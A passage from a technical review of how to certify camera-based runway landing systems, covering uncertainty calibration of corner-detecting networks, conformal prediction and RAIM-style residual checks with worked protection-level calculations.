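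The proof holds only if nothing else in the image looks like a runway and no unwanted pixels touch the area close to the real one. A parallel runway breaks the first condition, and a vehicle on the runway breaks the second. The proof also doesn't cover fog that hides part of the runway.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry's experiment used a model runway 30 cm long and black-and-white images of 640 × 480 pixels from an event camera, which records changes in brightness. They kept the camera on the centreline and divided small ranges of height, distance and pitch into 27 regions. Preparing the filters took a laptop processor about 20 minutes per region, nine hours in total. Dividing each of the six pose parameters into ten intervals would create a million regions, which would take the same processor 38 years. Many computers could share the work, but the number of regions still grows very quickly as each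 one shrinks.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) extends the idea to all six pose parameters and finds the pose without a trained network. The method calculates in advance which pixels each region of poses could light up. It then discards the regions that can't explain a given image and uses the visible corners of the runway markings to narrow down the rest. In 100 simulated images of 200 × 200 pixels, the final set of poses always contained the true one. These advance calculations took between 10 minutes and 1.9 hours, depending on the marking.

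Each image then took between 2.1 and 2.8 seconds on average. An aircraft at 70 knots flies about 100 m in 2.8 seconds, so the software would need to be much faster. For the most detailed marking, the number 30, the final set of poses filled on average 0.16% of the original range. Because the range has six dimensions, each would still be about a third of its original width if the method had narrowed all six equally.

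Ladner and colleagues also tested on 138 real images of a road vehicle sign, and the true pose was always in the set. They allowed for up to 1% wrong pixels but assumed that noise never erased the sign's edges, which is the assumption most likely to fail for a runway in haze.

*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) includes the aircraft's motion, using reachability analysis to show that a simulated air taxi stays clear of obstacles and lands within its pad, including when a camera locates the pad. This is closer to what a safety assessment needs than a pixel tolerance is. But the researchers removed some simulated cases by hand because they considered them unrealistic, so the proof also depends on that judgement.

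### What each method can contribute to a safety argument

| Method | What a good result supports | What it assumes | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out landings | An upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | The landings are independent and typical of service | Evidence for very low rates or untested conditions |
| Generalisation bounds | A limit on the gap between development and service | Independent images from an unchanging distribution | A useful number for a large network and rare failures |
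| Bayesian safety validation | A map of likely failures and an estimate of their probability | The simulator, the surrogate and the assumed conditions are realistic | A guarantee that it has found every failure region |
| Formal verification | No violation anywhere in a defined set of images or poses | The set and the camera model match reality | The share of real images that belong to the set |

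Formal verification alone doesn't give a failure rate. If it proves that the system can't fail on a set of images, the failure rate is at most the probability that a landing produces an image outside that set. Showing that this probability is below 10⁻⁵ still takes 300,000 landings, unless an in-flight check can detect and reject those images. Such a check is difficult for Santa Cruz and Shoukry's method, because deciding whether stray pixels touch the runway requires knowing where the runway is.

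The methods work better in sequence. A developer can search for failures in the simulator first, when changes are still easy to make, and then repair the network or narrow the ODD. Formal verification suits parts with exact geometry and small, well-defined image changes. Testing on recorded landings not used in development should come last, because any later change to the network would invalidate the results. If the network handled all 30,000 landings without a failure, the results would support a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per landing.

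A developer can't claim a rate below one in a million by multiplying that figure by the 5.8 × 10⁻³ from a simulator search, because both figures are for the same network and the same haze could cause both sets of failures.

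## Calibrating the model's stated uncertainty

Testing on past landings gives an average failure rate, which doesn't show how accurate the corner positions are in the current frame. Haze may blur the runway's far corners but leave the near ones sharp. The network therefore has to output an error estimate for each corner as well as its position.

Later stages of the system depend on these uncertainty estimates. The PnP solver weights each keypoint by 1/σ², so a corner with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels counts 16 times as much as one with 2 pixels. The navigation filter uses the estimates to weight the camera relative to other instruments. The error bound that Bruvik and colleagues calculate is proportional to them, so if the network's standard deviations are half as large as they should be, the bound is too.

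### How a network learns to estimate its own error

The network that Valentin and colleagues built in 2025 finds each corner with an operation called soft argmax. ResNet18, the smallest of the three standard networks they adapted, reduces a 224 × 224 crop to a 7 × 7 grid of image features. An added layer with about 2,000 weights turns these features into a score for every cell, with a separate grid for each corner. Soft argmax converts the scores to probabilities and averages the cell positions:

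P_ij = exp(h_ij) / Σ exp(h)  and  x̂ = Σ P_ij · j / (W − 1)

Here h_ij is the score in row i and column j, both counted from zero, and W is the number of columns. x̂ runs from 0 at the left edge of the crop to 1 at the right, and the vertical position works the same way. If column 3 holds 70% of the probability and column 4 holds 30%, x̂ is 3.3/6 = 0.55, or 123 pixels from the left. Moving one percentage point of probability between the two columns shifts the estimated position by 0.37 pixels, although the columns are 37 pixels apart.

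Averaging can give the wrong position when two places look like the same runway corner. If the model assigns half the probability to the true corner and half to a taxiway junction, the average falls midway between them, where there may be only grass.

A second added layer outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. It computes this from the image features, not from the spread of the scores, so two competing peaks don't automatically produce a large deviation. The network has to learn from its training errors which images should get a large deviation.

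Nobody labels the images with the correct uncertainty. The network learns it by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is low when the true corner position was probable under the network's prediction. In its standard Gaussian form, leaving out a constant, the penalty is

L = (1/K) Σₖ [ ½ (yₖ − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (yₖ − μₖ) + ½ ln |Cₖ| ]

where K is the number of keypoints, yₖ is the true position of keypoint k and μₖ is the predicted one. Cₖ is the covariance matrix, which here has the two squared standard deviations on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and |Cₖ| is its determinant. For one coordinate with an error of e pixels, this becomes ½(e/σ)² + ln σ.

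With an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 7.3 if the stated standard deviation σ is 0.5, 1.2 if σ is 2, and 2.1 if σ is 8. The penalty rises more when σ is too small than when it is too large. Over many similar images, the average penalty is lowest when σ equals the root-mean-square error on those images.

Valentin and colleagues print the logarithm term without the factor ½. Minimising that version would make every standard deviation about 29% too small, so each would need to be widened by 41%. The team needed to widen theirs by only about 20%, so the omission is probably a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the network from the paper should restore the factor.

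The team trained on 10,093 LARD images and validated on 1,261. For comparison, they also gave each network an ordinary output layer that calculates the coordinates directly from all the features.

| Standard network | Mean pixel error, ordinary output layer | Mean pixel error, soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

The models process 30 to 60 frames per second, but that doesn't count the time needed to find the runway, because the team used images already cropped around it. In flight, when the software converts corner positions from the resized crop to the full frame, it also has to scale the deviations.

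The team split the images at random rather than by runway, so the same runways probably appeared in training and validation. The pixel errors and the calibration results below may therefore be better than they would be at a new airport.

### Reading a calibration curve and a sharpness histogram

A model is calibrated if its errors fall within its stated ranges as often as the stated probabilities imply. If the errors are Gaussian, half of them should fall within ±0.67σ and 95% within ±1.96σ, where σ is the model's stated standard deviation. To draw a calibration curve, an engineer divides each error by its stated σ, calculates the share of errors within each range, and plots the observed share against the expected one. A calibrated model produces a diagonal line. The following table shows the result for a model whose errors are 20% larger than its stated σ implies.

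| Range | Expected share of errors | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.67σ | 50% | 43% |
| ±1σ | 68% | 60% |
| ±1.64σ | 90% | 83% |
| ±1.96σ | 95% | 90% |
| ±2.58σ | 99% | 97% |

All five points lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean that its deviations are too large. Valentin and colleagues found slight overconfidence in the ResNet18 version and suggest that widening each deviation by about 20% would calibrate it fully on the validation images. A developer who chose the correction this way would need to confirm it on new images.

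A model can be calibrated on average and still be of little use. Suppose 80% of corners are clear, with a true σ of 0.5 pixels, and 20% are hazy, with a true σ of 3 pixels. If the model gives every corner a range of ±3.45 pixels, that range contains 95% of all errors. But it extends to about seven times σ for the clear corners and contains only 75% of the errors on the hazy ones.

A sharpness histogram, which counts how often the model outputs each size of deviation, shows this. The histogram for the model in the example would have a single bar at about 1.8 pixels, while a better model's would have a tall bar at 0.5 and a short one at 3. In the 2025 experiment, the typical deviation was about 1 pixel, similar to the actual errors. Neither chart shows whether the model assigns the large deviations to the right images, so the developer should also draw separate calibration curves for different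 distances, light and visibility.

### From pixels to metres

Valentin and colleagues compared three ways of turning corner uncertainty into position uncertainty in 2024. The fastest assumes that small changes in position move the corners in proportion. It solves PnP once and then calculates

C_pos = (Jᵀ · C_px⁻¹ · J)⁻¹

where C_px is the covariance of the corner coordinates in pixels, C_pos is the covariance of the position in metres, and J lists how many pixels each coordinate moves when the aircraft moves 1 m in each direction.

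When the example camera is 1 km from the threshold, moving it 1 m sideways shifts both near corners horizontally by 7.35 pixels in the same direction, while moving it 1 m closer shifts them by only 0.18 pixels, in opposite directions. If the camera's orientation is known and each corner has a σ of 1 pixel, the formula gives a σ of 0.10 m for sideways position and 3.8 m for distance, using only the horizontal positions of these two corners.

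The other two methods estimate uncertainty from many possible positions instead of a formula. One repeatedly adds simulated noise to the corners and solves PnP, then measures the spread of the answers. The other, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), samples positions from a rough prior range in proportion to how well each explains the corners. The team tested all three methods on 300 random positions several kilometres from a runway, with simulated noise.

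| Method | Time per estimate | Gaussian noise | Long-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 0.4 ms | Calibrated | Not calibrated |
| Repeated PnP, 300 samples | 188 ms | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| MCMC, 300 samples | 105 ms | Calibrated | Calibrated, and sharper |

At 30 frames a second, the computer has 33 ms per frame, so only the linear method is fast enough. A system that sends the filter one measurement a second could use MCMC. In the long-tailed test, each coordinate's noise had a σ of 1 pixel three-quarters of the time and 3 pixels the rest. Real corner errors may well follow a similar pattern, mostly small but occasionally large.

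The team also tested noise with a correlation of 0.7 between corners, because they had sometimes seen correlated errors in real measurements. All three methods handled this noise when given the correlation but became overconfident without it. In the two-corner example, a correlation of 0.7 makes the true sideways σ 30% larger than the formula gives for independent errors. The distance σ becomes 45% smaller, because a shift that both corners share doesn't change the runway's apparent width. The 2025 network doesn't output the correlation between corners, so its pose uncertainty can be wrong even if every corner's σ is right.

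Calibration in each direction doesn't guarantee calibration of the position as a whole. If three independent coordinates each fall within their predicted range 95% of the time, all three do so at once only 86% of the time. When Valentin and colleagues ran a Kalman filter over a recorded approach, each coordinate remained calibrated but the three together did not, and the team suspects errors in the covariances between coordinates. The covariance between distance and height matters for landing because it affects whether errors in the two can partly cancel or add up along the glide slope.

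Spacing the measurements a second apart brought the correlation between successive errors below a third, but not necessarily to zero. If the correlation was a third and fell by the same factor with each extra second between measurements, the average of a long series of measurements would have a σ about 1.4 times what the filter assumes. The test covered only one approach, so it can't show how often either problem would matter.

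### Adding uncertainty to a network that is already trained

Training a network to predict positions and deviations together can change the positions it predicts, so a developer who has already tested the network would have to retest it. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* presents a method that avoids this for YOLO-Pose, a family of networks that find objects and their keypoints in one pass. The team, mostly from Airbus, freezes the trained network and adds layers that output only the uncertainty. The added layers increased the processing time on a graphics processor from 20.7 to 23.9 ms per image for the smallest version of one model.

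The added layers output a full 2 × 2 covariance matrix for each keypoint, describing an ellipse that can be tilted. These layers are trained on the frozen network's errors, using the standard likelihood penalty with its factor ½. The team gives more weight to detections that the system would keep during operation, and to small objects so that a distant runway counts as much as a near one. The team then fits one scaling factor per keypoint on separate images, because errors on training images are usually smaller than errors in operation.

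The team first tested the method on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which the keypoints are people's joints. For the larger version of the same model, scaling the Gaussian reduced the average mismatch between predicted and actual error sizes from 15% to 8%, but the average gap on the calibration curve grew from 2.5 to 6 percentage points. A few very large errors had raised the deviations, making the ranges for ordinary errors too wide. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, which gives large errors more probability, cut the gap to 0.2 points.

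The heavy tails arise partly because YOLO-Pose's training penalty levels off for large errors, so training does little to correct a keypoint that is far out of place.

For landing, the team used more than a million real images from approaches to several airports, by day and night, starting about 6 km out. They kept the Gaussian because their navigation filter requires it, and it fitted the landing data much better than it fitted COCO. They attribute this to the runway's more regular geometry and fewer hidden keypoints. Testing on these real images gives much stronger evidence than testing on synthetic ones, but the dataset is private. The paper gives the share of images in each subset but doesn't say whether frames from one landing were kept in the same subset.

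The stated uncertainty was less well calibrated for position in metres than for the corners in pixels. The team attributes this to small errors in the camera's assumed focal length and mounting angle, and to the linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate when the runway is small in the image. Like a heading error, a mounting error of 0.01° shifts the example camera's whole image by more than the typical deviation in the 2025 experiment. The network can't learn this error from corner labels, so the developer has to measure it and add it to the pose uncertainty separately.

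The team also discards keypoints with very large deviations, which improved calibration on the landing images. But if the solver must also find the orientation, the residual check needs all four corners, so discarding any of them prevents the check. If another instrument supplies the orientation, two corners are enough to find the position and a third provides a check.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

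Conformal prediction produces error ranges without assuming a Gaussian or any other distribution. The developer runs the finished network on n calibration images, gives each a score that increases with the error, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For an allowed miss rate α, the limit is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, a 2025 paper on alerts for test flights, gives the guarantee: a new score exceeds the limit with probability at most α. The reason is that if the new image is like the others, its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With 99 images and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest score.

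The number of calibration images limits how small α can be. For α = 10⁻⁵, the developer needs at least 99,999. With fewer, k is larger than n, and only an unlimited error range satisfies the guarantee.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the box around the runway. The box must contain the whole runway, or cropping the image to it will cut off a corner. Two standard detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on average precision for LARD test images, but their scores fell to about 1 when a box also had to contain the whole runway to count as correct.

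The team therefore enlarged each box by margins taken from the calibration errors. They divided α equally among the four sides so that the guarantee covered all of them together. With α = 30%, the enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, above the guaranteed 70%. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and on whether they were fixed in pixels or proportional to the box. The stricter score rose to between 53 and 57.

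This shows that the method works at a miss rate far too high for landing. Reducing α to 10⁻⁵ would leave 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for each side of the box and require about 400,000 calibration images, more than three times as many as LARD 2.0 contains. The boxes might also become so large that the resized crop would lose the detail needed to locate the corners.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes a version for keypoints developed by Yang and Pavone. This version multiplies each keypoint's error by the network's confidence and takes the largest result in the image as the score. If the limit on the score is 2 pixels, a keypoint with confidence 0.8 gets a circle of radius 2.5 pixels, and one with confidence 0.4 gets a radius of 5. Because the guarantee covers all the keypoints at once, it also applies to the pose. With probability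 at least 1 − α, the true pose is among those that place every keypoint inside its circle.

All these guarantees require exchangeability, which means that reordering the new image and the calibration images would not change their joint probability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that real data often violate this condition and that the ranges may then miss the target rate. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on familiar data but failed when only the mix of diagnoses changed, because error rates differed by diagnosis.

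A landing camera faces similar changes. A new airport may have different markings, real images differ from synthetic ones, and neighbouring frames share errors. The guarantee is also an average over all images. A system with α = 1% could meet it while failing on every image from approaches in haze with low sun, if those images made up 1% of the total. If the developer knows that such approaches will be more common in service, giving them more weight in the calibration set can correct the limit, but weighting can't help with fog if the set contains no images of it.

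### Very rare errors and unfamiliar images

The 1,261 validation images in the 2025 experiment provide 10,088 corner coordinates. If the model is calibrated, these coordinates would contain on average only 0.1 errors large enough to occur once in 100,000 coordinates, so the calibration curve provides almost no evidence about errors that rare. The Gaussian formula still gives a probability for them, but if the true standard deviations are 20% larger than stated, errors that should occur once in 100,000 coordinates occur 23 times as often.

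Long tails make the problem worse. For the long-tailed noise in the 2024 experiment, a Gaussian with the correct overall σ gives a 95% range that contains 93.5% of the errors, which is close, but errors that it predicts once in 100,000 times occur about 270 times as often as predicted. Increasing σ by 61% would correct the rate at that level but would also increase the error bound by 61%, and a developer can calculate this correction only if they know the shape of the tail. This is a reason to give badly misplaced corners a separate fault probability, as Bruvik and colleagues do.

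Unfamiliar images are a more basic difficulty. The network learns its deviations from its errors on the training images, and the likelihood penalty does not force the deviations to grow on kinds of images it never trained on. The Airbus team saw this on an approach to Charlotte in fog, conditions that differed from its training data. The network failed in several frames, and its deviations did not consistently increase. A navigation filter would give those positions too much weight unless a separate check rejected them.

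## Testing each frame against runway geometry and bounding the error

Runway geometry provides a check that doesn't depend on the network detecting its own errors. The four corners of a flat rectangle of known size can appear in an image only in certain arrangements. If the network puts one corner in the wrong place, usually no camera pose fits all four. Satellite receivers use the same idea, called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), to find faulty signals.

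### How a satellite receiver checks its own position

A GPS receiver measures its distance to each satellite in view. It must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so four satellites give a position but no way to check it. Stanford SCPNT's *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* explains that with more satellites, the extra distances should agree with the computed position, and one that differs significantly may indicate a fault.

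According to Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, a receiver using five satellites can detect a fault and warn the user. With six, it can also identify and exclude the faulty satellite and keep working. The entry puts the failure probability of the GPS service at about 10⁻⁴ per hour, but some operations allow an integrity risk of only 10⁻⁷ per hour. For those operations, the check can miss at most one failure in 1,000. The check usually assumes that only one satellite fails at a time.

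The same scheme applies to runway corners. Four corners give eight numbers, two more than the pose needs, which is enough to detect a misplaced corner but not to identify it. If the software drops any one corner, the other three give exactly six numbers, and a pose will normally fit them perfectly whether or not the dropped corner was the misplaced one. The system therefore has to reject the whole frame. With a fifth keypoint, the system could drop each keypoint in turn and see which remaining set fits, but Bruvik and colleagues leave this for later work.

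### The residual test

In 2025, Valentin and colleagues adapted RAIM to the corner network described earlier. The test has four steps:

1. The solver finds the pose that best fits the predicted corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. The software projects the surveyed corners back into the image from that pose.
3. It subtracts these positions from the predicted ones to get the residuals, and divides each residual by the standard deviation that the network stated for that coordinate.
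4. It combines the results into a single number, the residual norm, and compares it with a threshold.

The residual norm is

s = √( Σₖ [ (Δuₖ / σᵤₖ)² + (Δvₖ / σᵥₖ)² ] )

where Δuₖ and Δvₖ are the horizontal and vertical residuals of corner k, and σᵤₖ and σᵥₖ are the stated standard deviations. The system rejects the frame if s is greater than the threshold τ.

If the corner errors are independent and Gaussian with the stated deviations, s² follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables. The number of variables in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, equals the number of spare measurements. With two degrees of freedom, the probability of a false alarm is exp(−τ²/2), so a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ requires a threshold of τ = 4.8. If another instrument supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain, which raises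 the degrees of freedom to five and the threshold to about 5.6.

The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper appears to reverse the rule. It calculates the chi-squared probability density at s² and rejects the frame if the density is above the threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at zero, so the printed rule would reject the frames in which the corners fit best. The paper's text describes the opposite behaviour, and Bruvik and colleagues give the correct rule, which is to reject a frame when the residual norm exceeds the threshold.

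The test depends on well-calibrated deviations. If errors were 20% larger than stated, roughly the overconfidence of the 2025 network, the false-alarm rate would rise from 10⁻⁵ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or an average of 0.6 false alarms in an approach of 1,800 frames. Deviations that are too large shrink s, which lowers the false-alarm rate but lets bigger faults through. Slightly overstating the deviations therefore makes the test less sensitive, although the paper recommends it as a way to keep the test sensitive. A better reason to overstate them is that larger deviations also widen the error bound derived below.

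### A runway end misplaced by 184 m

Valentin and colleagues show one image in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. To find out whether the test catches this kind of mistake in general, they shifted the far corners by the same 184 m in the network's predictions for all their validation images and compared the residual statistics with those from the unaltered predictions. The unaltered ones closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve, and the shifted ones were clearly separate.

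This is good evidence that the test works on a large, artificial fault, but the paper gives no detection rate and tries only one size of error. The result also depends on the geometry. Suppose the example camera is level, 1 km from the threshold and 150 m up, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel per coordinate. Moving the far end 184 m closer shifts each far corner down by 13.3 pixels and outwards by 2.2. The solver can fit the downward shift by placing the aircraft 2.5 m lower with its nose 0.14° higher. Only the 2.2-pixel outward shifts remain, which gives a residual norm of about 3.1, well below the threshold of 4.8. With noise included, the test would reject only about 6% of such frames.

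The resulting position error is modest, although a height error of 2.5 m moves the landing point by almost 50 m on a 3° slope. If another instrument supplies the orientation, the solver can no longer adjust the pitch. The residual norm then rises to about 13, above the threshold of 5.6, and the test would catch nearly every case. A developer therefore has to repeat the experiment with the actual camera, runway lengths and approach path.

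### From a passed test to a protection level

A frame that passes may still contain a fault, so the protection level has to allow for it. Bruvik and colleagues calculate a separate protection level for each axis of the pose.

The method starts with a list of fault hypotheses: no corner is misplaced, one particular corner is, or several are. It assumes the network misplaces each corner independently with probability p. For four corners, the probability of no fault is (1 − p)⁴, and the probability that one given corner is the only faulty one is p(1 − p)³. With four corners, the method can't monitor two simultaneous faults, because the remaining two corners couldn't determine the pose. It therefore subtracts the probability of such combinations from the integrity budget, the permitted probability of hazardous misleading information.

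The method splits the budget equally between ordinary noise and undetected faults. It divides the fault half among single-corner faults in proportion to their probabilities. Dividing the fault half by the total probability of a single-corner fault gives the share of these faults that the test is allowed to miss.

Next comes the direction of the fault. A corner can be wrong in any direction in the image, and some directions are more dangerous than others. The method looks for the one with the largest ratio

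g = (position error that the fault causes) / (residual norm that the fault causes)

which engineers call the failure-mode slope. A high slope means that the fault moves the position a long way and leaves little trace. Joerger, Chan and Pervan (2014), in *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM*, derived the satellite version of this calculation, which Bruvik and colleagues apply to corners.

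The calculation still needs a fault size. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains that a fault just large enough to bring the residual norm to the threshold by itself is too small to use, because noise pushes the norm below the threshold about half the time and the test then misses the fault. The calculation therefore increases the fault until the test misses it only as often as the budget permits. Without noise, this larger fault would produce a residual norm of λ, the square root of the non-centrality parameter.

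The protection level is the sum of a fault part and a noise part:

PL = g_max · λ + k · σ_pos

Here g_max is the highest slope among all the corners, σ_pos is the standard deviation of the position along the chosen axis, and k is the number of standard deviations needed to cover the noise half of the budget.

The sideways, vertical and distance bounds each have their own probability of failing. If that probability is 10⁻⁵ for each, the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁵. A designer who needs all three to hold has to divide the total allowed probability of failure among them.

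### The numbers for four corners

The values below come from the formulas of Bruvik and colleagues for the case where the solver must find the full pose. They use the rate given earlier, p = 10⁻⁴, and the earlier budgets of 10⁻⁵ each for false alarms and misleading information.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no fault | (1 − 10⁻⁴)⁴ | 0.9996 |
| Probability of exactly one fault | 4 × 10⁻⁴ × (1 − 10⁻⁴)³ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
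| Probability of two or more faults | about 6 × (10⁻⁴)² | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Threshold τ | √(−2 · ln(10⁻⁵ / 0.9996)) | 4.80 |
| Share of faults the test may miss | ½ × (10⁻⁵ − 6 × 10⁻⁸) / (4.0 × 10⁻⁴) | 0.0124 |
| Fault size λ | Value at which the test misses 1.24% of faults | 6.96 |
| Noise multiplier k | Gaussian range exceeded with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.57 |

λ can be pictured by treating the residual, which has two degrees of freedom, as a point in a plane. Without a fault, noise scatters the point around the centre of a circle of radius 4.80, and the test accepts any point inside the circle. A fault moves the centre of the scatter away from the centre of the circle. When the two centres are 6.96 apart, only 1.24% of points land inside.

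The slope depends on where the camera is. For the example camera, 1 km out and 150 m up, the worst fault for distance is a sideways error in one of the near corners. Each pixel of error changes the apparent width of the near end by a pixel, which changes the computed distance by 2.7 m. At that new distance, the apparent width of the far end should change by a sixteenth of a pixel, because the far end is four times as far away and the effect falls with the square of the distance. This mismatch at the far end is the only sign of the fault. It adds 0.044 to the residual norm per pixel of error, so the slope is 2.7/0.044, or about 61 m per unit of residual.

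The fault part of the bound is then 61 × 6.96, or about 425 m. The standard deviation of the distance is 3.8 m, so the noise part is 4.57 × 3.8, or about 17 m. The total of about 440 m agrees with the simulation by Bruvik and colleagues, which gave just over 400 m. Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of a fault. The near corner can be off by 158 pixels, or 21 m on the ground, before the test catches such a fault often enough.

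For this kind of fault, the formulas reduce to approximately

fault part ≈ √2 · λ · (d + L)² / (f · W)

where d is the distance to the threshold, L is the runway's length, W is its width and f is the focal length in pixels. The distance that matters is d + L, the distance to the far end, because only the far end can reveal the fault. Flying closer therefore helps less than one might expect. The fault part is about 660 m at a distance of 2 km, 425 m at 1 km and still about 330 m at 500 m. On a longer runway, the bound would be larger.

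### What the simulations found

Bruvik and colleagues simulated the example camera with independent Gaussian noise of 1 pixel per coordinate. With four corners on a 3° approach, the simulation gave the bounds already mentioned for 2 km from the threshold.

| Axis | Solver finds full pose | Another instrument supplies orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the track | Over 700 m | Under 140 m |
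| Sideways and height | Between 24 and 52 m | About 2.5 m sideways, 6 m in height |

The bound on pitch was below 0.5°, but the bounds on roll and yaw were above 4°. The team attributes the large position bounds to this uncertainty in roll and yaw, and suggests adding features that would constrain those angles.

Adding keypoints along the runway's edges reduced the distance bound from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30. The camera was 1 km out and 150 m up, and the solver found the full pose. Most of the gain comes from better error checking, because a single misplaced corner near the threshold can be checked against nearby keypoints as well as those at the far end. For large numbers of keypoints, the noise part of the bound falls as the inverse square root of the number, and the fault part falls slightly faster.

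A camera 150 m up at that distance is well above a 3° approach path. At the normal height of about 52 m, with the 30 points evenly spaced along both edges, the noise part of the distance bound would be about a fifth larger, so 26 m is somewhat optimistic for a normal approach.

A larger difficulty is finding 30 points. A network can detect the runway's edge, but a plain painted line has nothing on it to mark a particular distance from the threshold. Useful keypoints need a visible feature with surveyed coordinates, such as the end of a threshold stripe or an aiming-point marking. Adding keypoints also makes a double fault more likely. Thirty keypoints form 435 pairs, so at p = 10⁻⁴ the probability of a double fault is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 43% of the integrity budget. Bruvik and colleagues therefore calculated additional bounds that allow for two simultaneous faults, which requires at least five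 keypoints. These bounds were larger, but the difference shrank as the number of keypoints grew.

### Errors that leave almost no residual

*RAIM and Failure Mode Slope* (Uwineza and Farrell, 2023) divides any measurement fault into two components. One looks exactly like a change in the quantity being estimated, so it shifts the estimate and leaves no residual. The other appears only in the residual and does not affect the estimate. The paper shows that if there are more faulty measurements than spare ones, some combination of faults is always undetectable. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, two more than the estimate needs. Two bad corners corrupt four coordinates, so the residual cannot reveal every fault that affects two corners.

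They also show that a fault can leave no residual when there are only as many faulty measurements as spare ones. This is the case with a single bad corner, which makes two measurements faulty when two are spare. In the example above, the bad corner does leave a residual, but a very small one.

Corner errors that occur together are more worrying than single ones, because a network predicts all four corners from the same crop. Suppose every corner is 10 pixels too far to one side, perhaps because the software put the crop back in the wrong place on the full image. Turning the example camera by 10/7,353 radians, or 0.08°, moves all four corners by almost the same amount. The error in the solver's estimate is therefore mainly in the heading, with yaw wrong by 0.08° and sideways position by only about 3 cm. The residual norm is about 0.01, which is too small for any practical threshold to catch.

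With the orientation supplied, the solver can't fit the shift by changing the yaw. At 1 km it instead moves the estimated aircraft position 1.6 m sideways. The corners no longer fit, because a real sideways movement would shift the near corners four times as far as the far ones. The residual norm rises to about 10, above the threshold of 5.6. However, shifting all the corners by the same 5 pixels gives a norm of only about 5, which would often pass.

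In both cases, the residual test cannot detect some error patterns. If the network places the near corners 88 pixels to one side and the far corners 22 pixels to the same side, the corners match the view from a camera 12 m further across. The position error then equals the provisional limit derived earlier, but the residual is zero. This could happen if the network traced a parallel strip of the same size instead of the assigned runway, because the test only checks whether the four corners form the expected rectangle.

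The test often misses errors in runway width. Suppose the network mistakes the outer edge of a paved shoulder for the runway's edge, 2 m too far out on both sides. At 1 km with an unknown orientation, the solver places the aircraft about 74 m too close and 14 m too low. The residual norm is about 4, so roughly three-quarters of such frames would pass. A database that gives the width as 49 m instead of 50 m adds only about 1 to the residual norm.

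Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect the fault when they are perfectly correlated. Their 2024 study describes how the solver can account for the correlation, if the developer knows it, by replacing the weights for individual corners with a matrix that covers every pair of coordinates. But none of the networks described so far, including the one in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, supplies the correlations between keypoints.

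Adding keypoints also helps less when their errors are correlated. By the formula used earlier for correlated frames, averaging 30 keypoints with a correlation of 0.2 reduces the error no more than averaging four or five independent ones.

Satellite navigation has the same problem. According to *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability*, no conventional RAIM method can detect simultaneous satellite faults, whether independent or from a common cause, reliably enough for LPV-200, a type of approach with tight alert limits. When a camera system has simultaneous faults with a common cause, that cause is usually inside the system, so the most direct remedy is to compare the camera's position estimate with one from an instrument that the same cause doesn't affect.

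### A guessed fault rate and a linear approximation

The rate p = 10⁻⁴ is an assumption. Alonso Alonso's *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* uses the observed behaviour of Europe's Galileo satellites, but no such record exists for runway corners. The match with the GPS figure of 10⁻⁴ is also misleading, because the GPS figure is a rate per hour. If p applies to each frame, a camera running at 30 frames a second would misplace each corner about 11 times an hour.

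If the true fault rate is 10⁻³ instead of the assumed 10⁻⁴, single faults are ten times as common as assumed and double faults a hundred times as common. The test still misses up to 1.24% of the worst single faults, so the total risk could reach about 6 × 10⁻⁵, six times the budget. A designer who knew the true rate could correct for this by enlarging the bound by only about 15%. Above a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻³, double faults alone would exceed the budget, and no bound from four corners would be large enough.

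The bound also relies on a linear approximation, in which moving the aircraft twice as far moves the corners twice as far in the image. This works for errors of a pixel or two, but the worst faults are a hundred times larger. Suppose the camera is really 1,000 m from the threshold and the network places one near corner 232 pixels too far out. With exact geometry, the computed distance is about 613 m, an error of 387 m. The residual norm is 6.96, so the bound is meant to cover a fault of this size. But the system calculates the bound at the computed position, where the linear formula gives only about 355 m, which is less than the actual error. A designer could add a margin or calculate the worst case with the exact projection.

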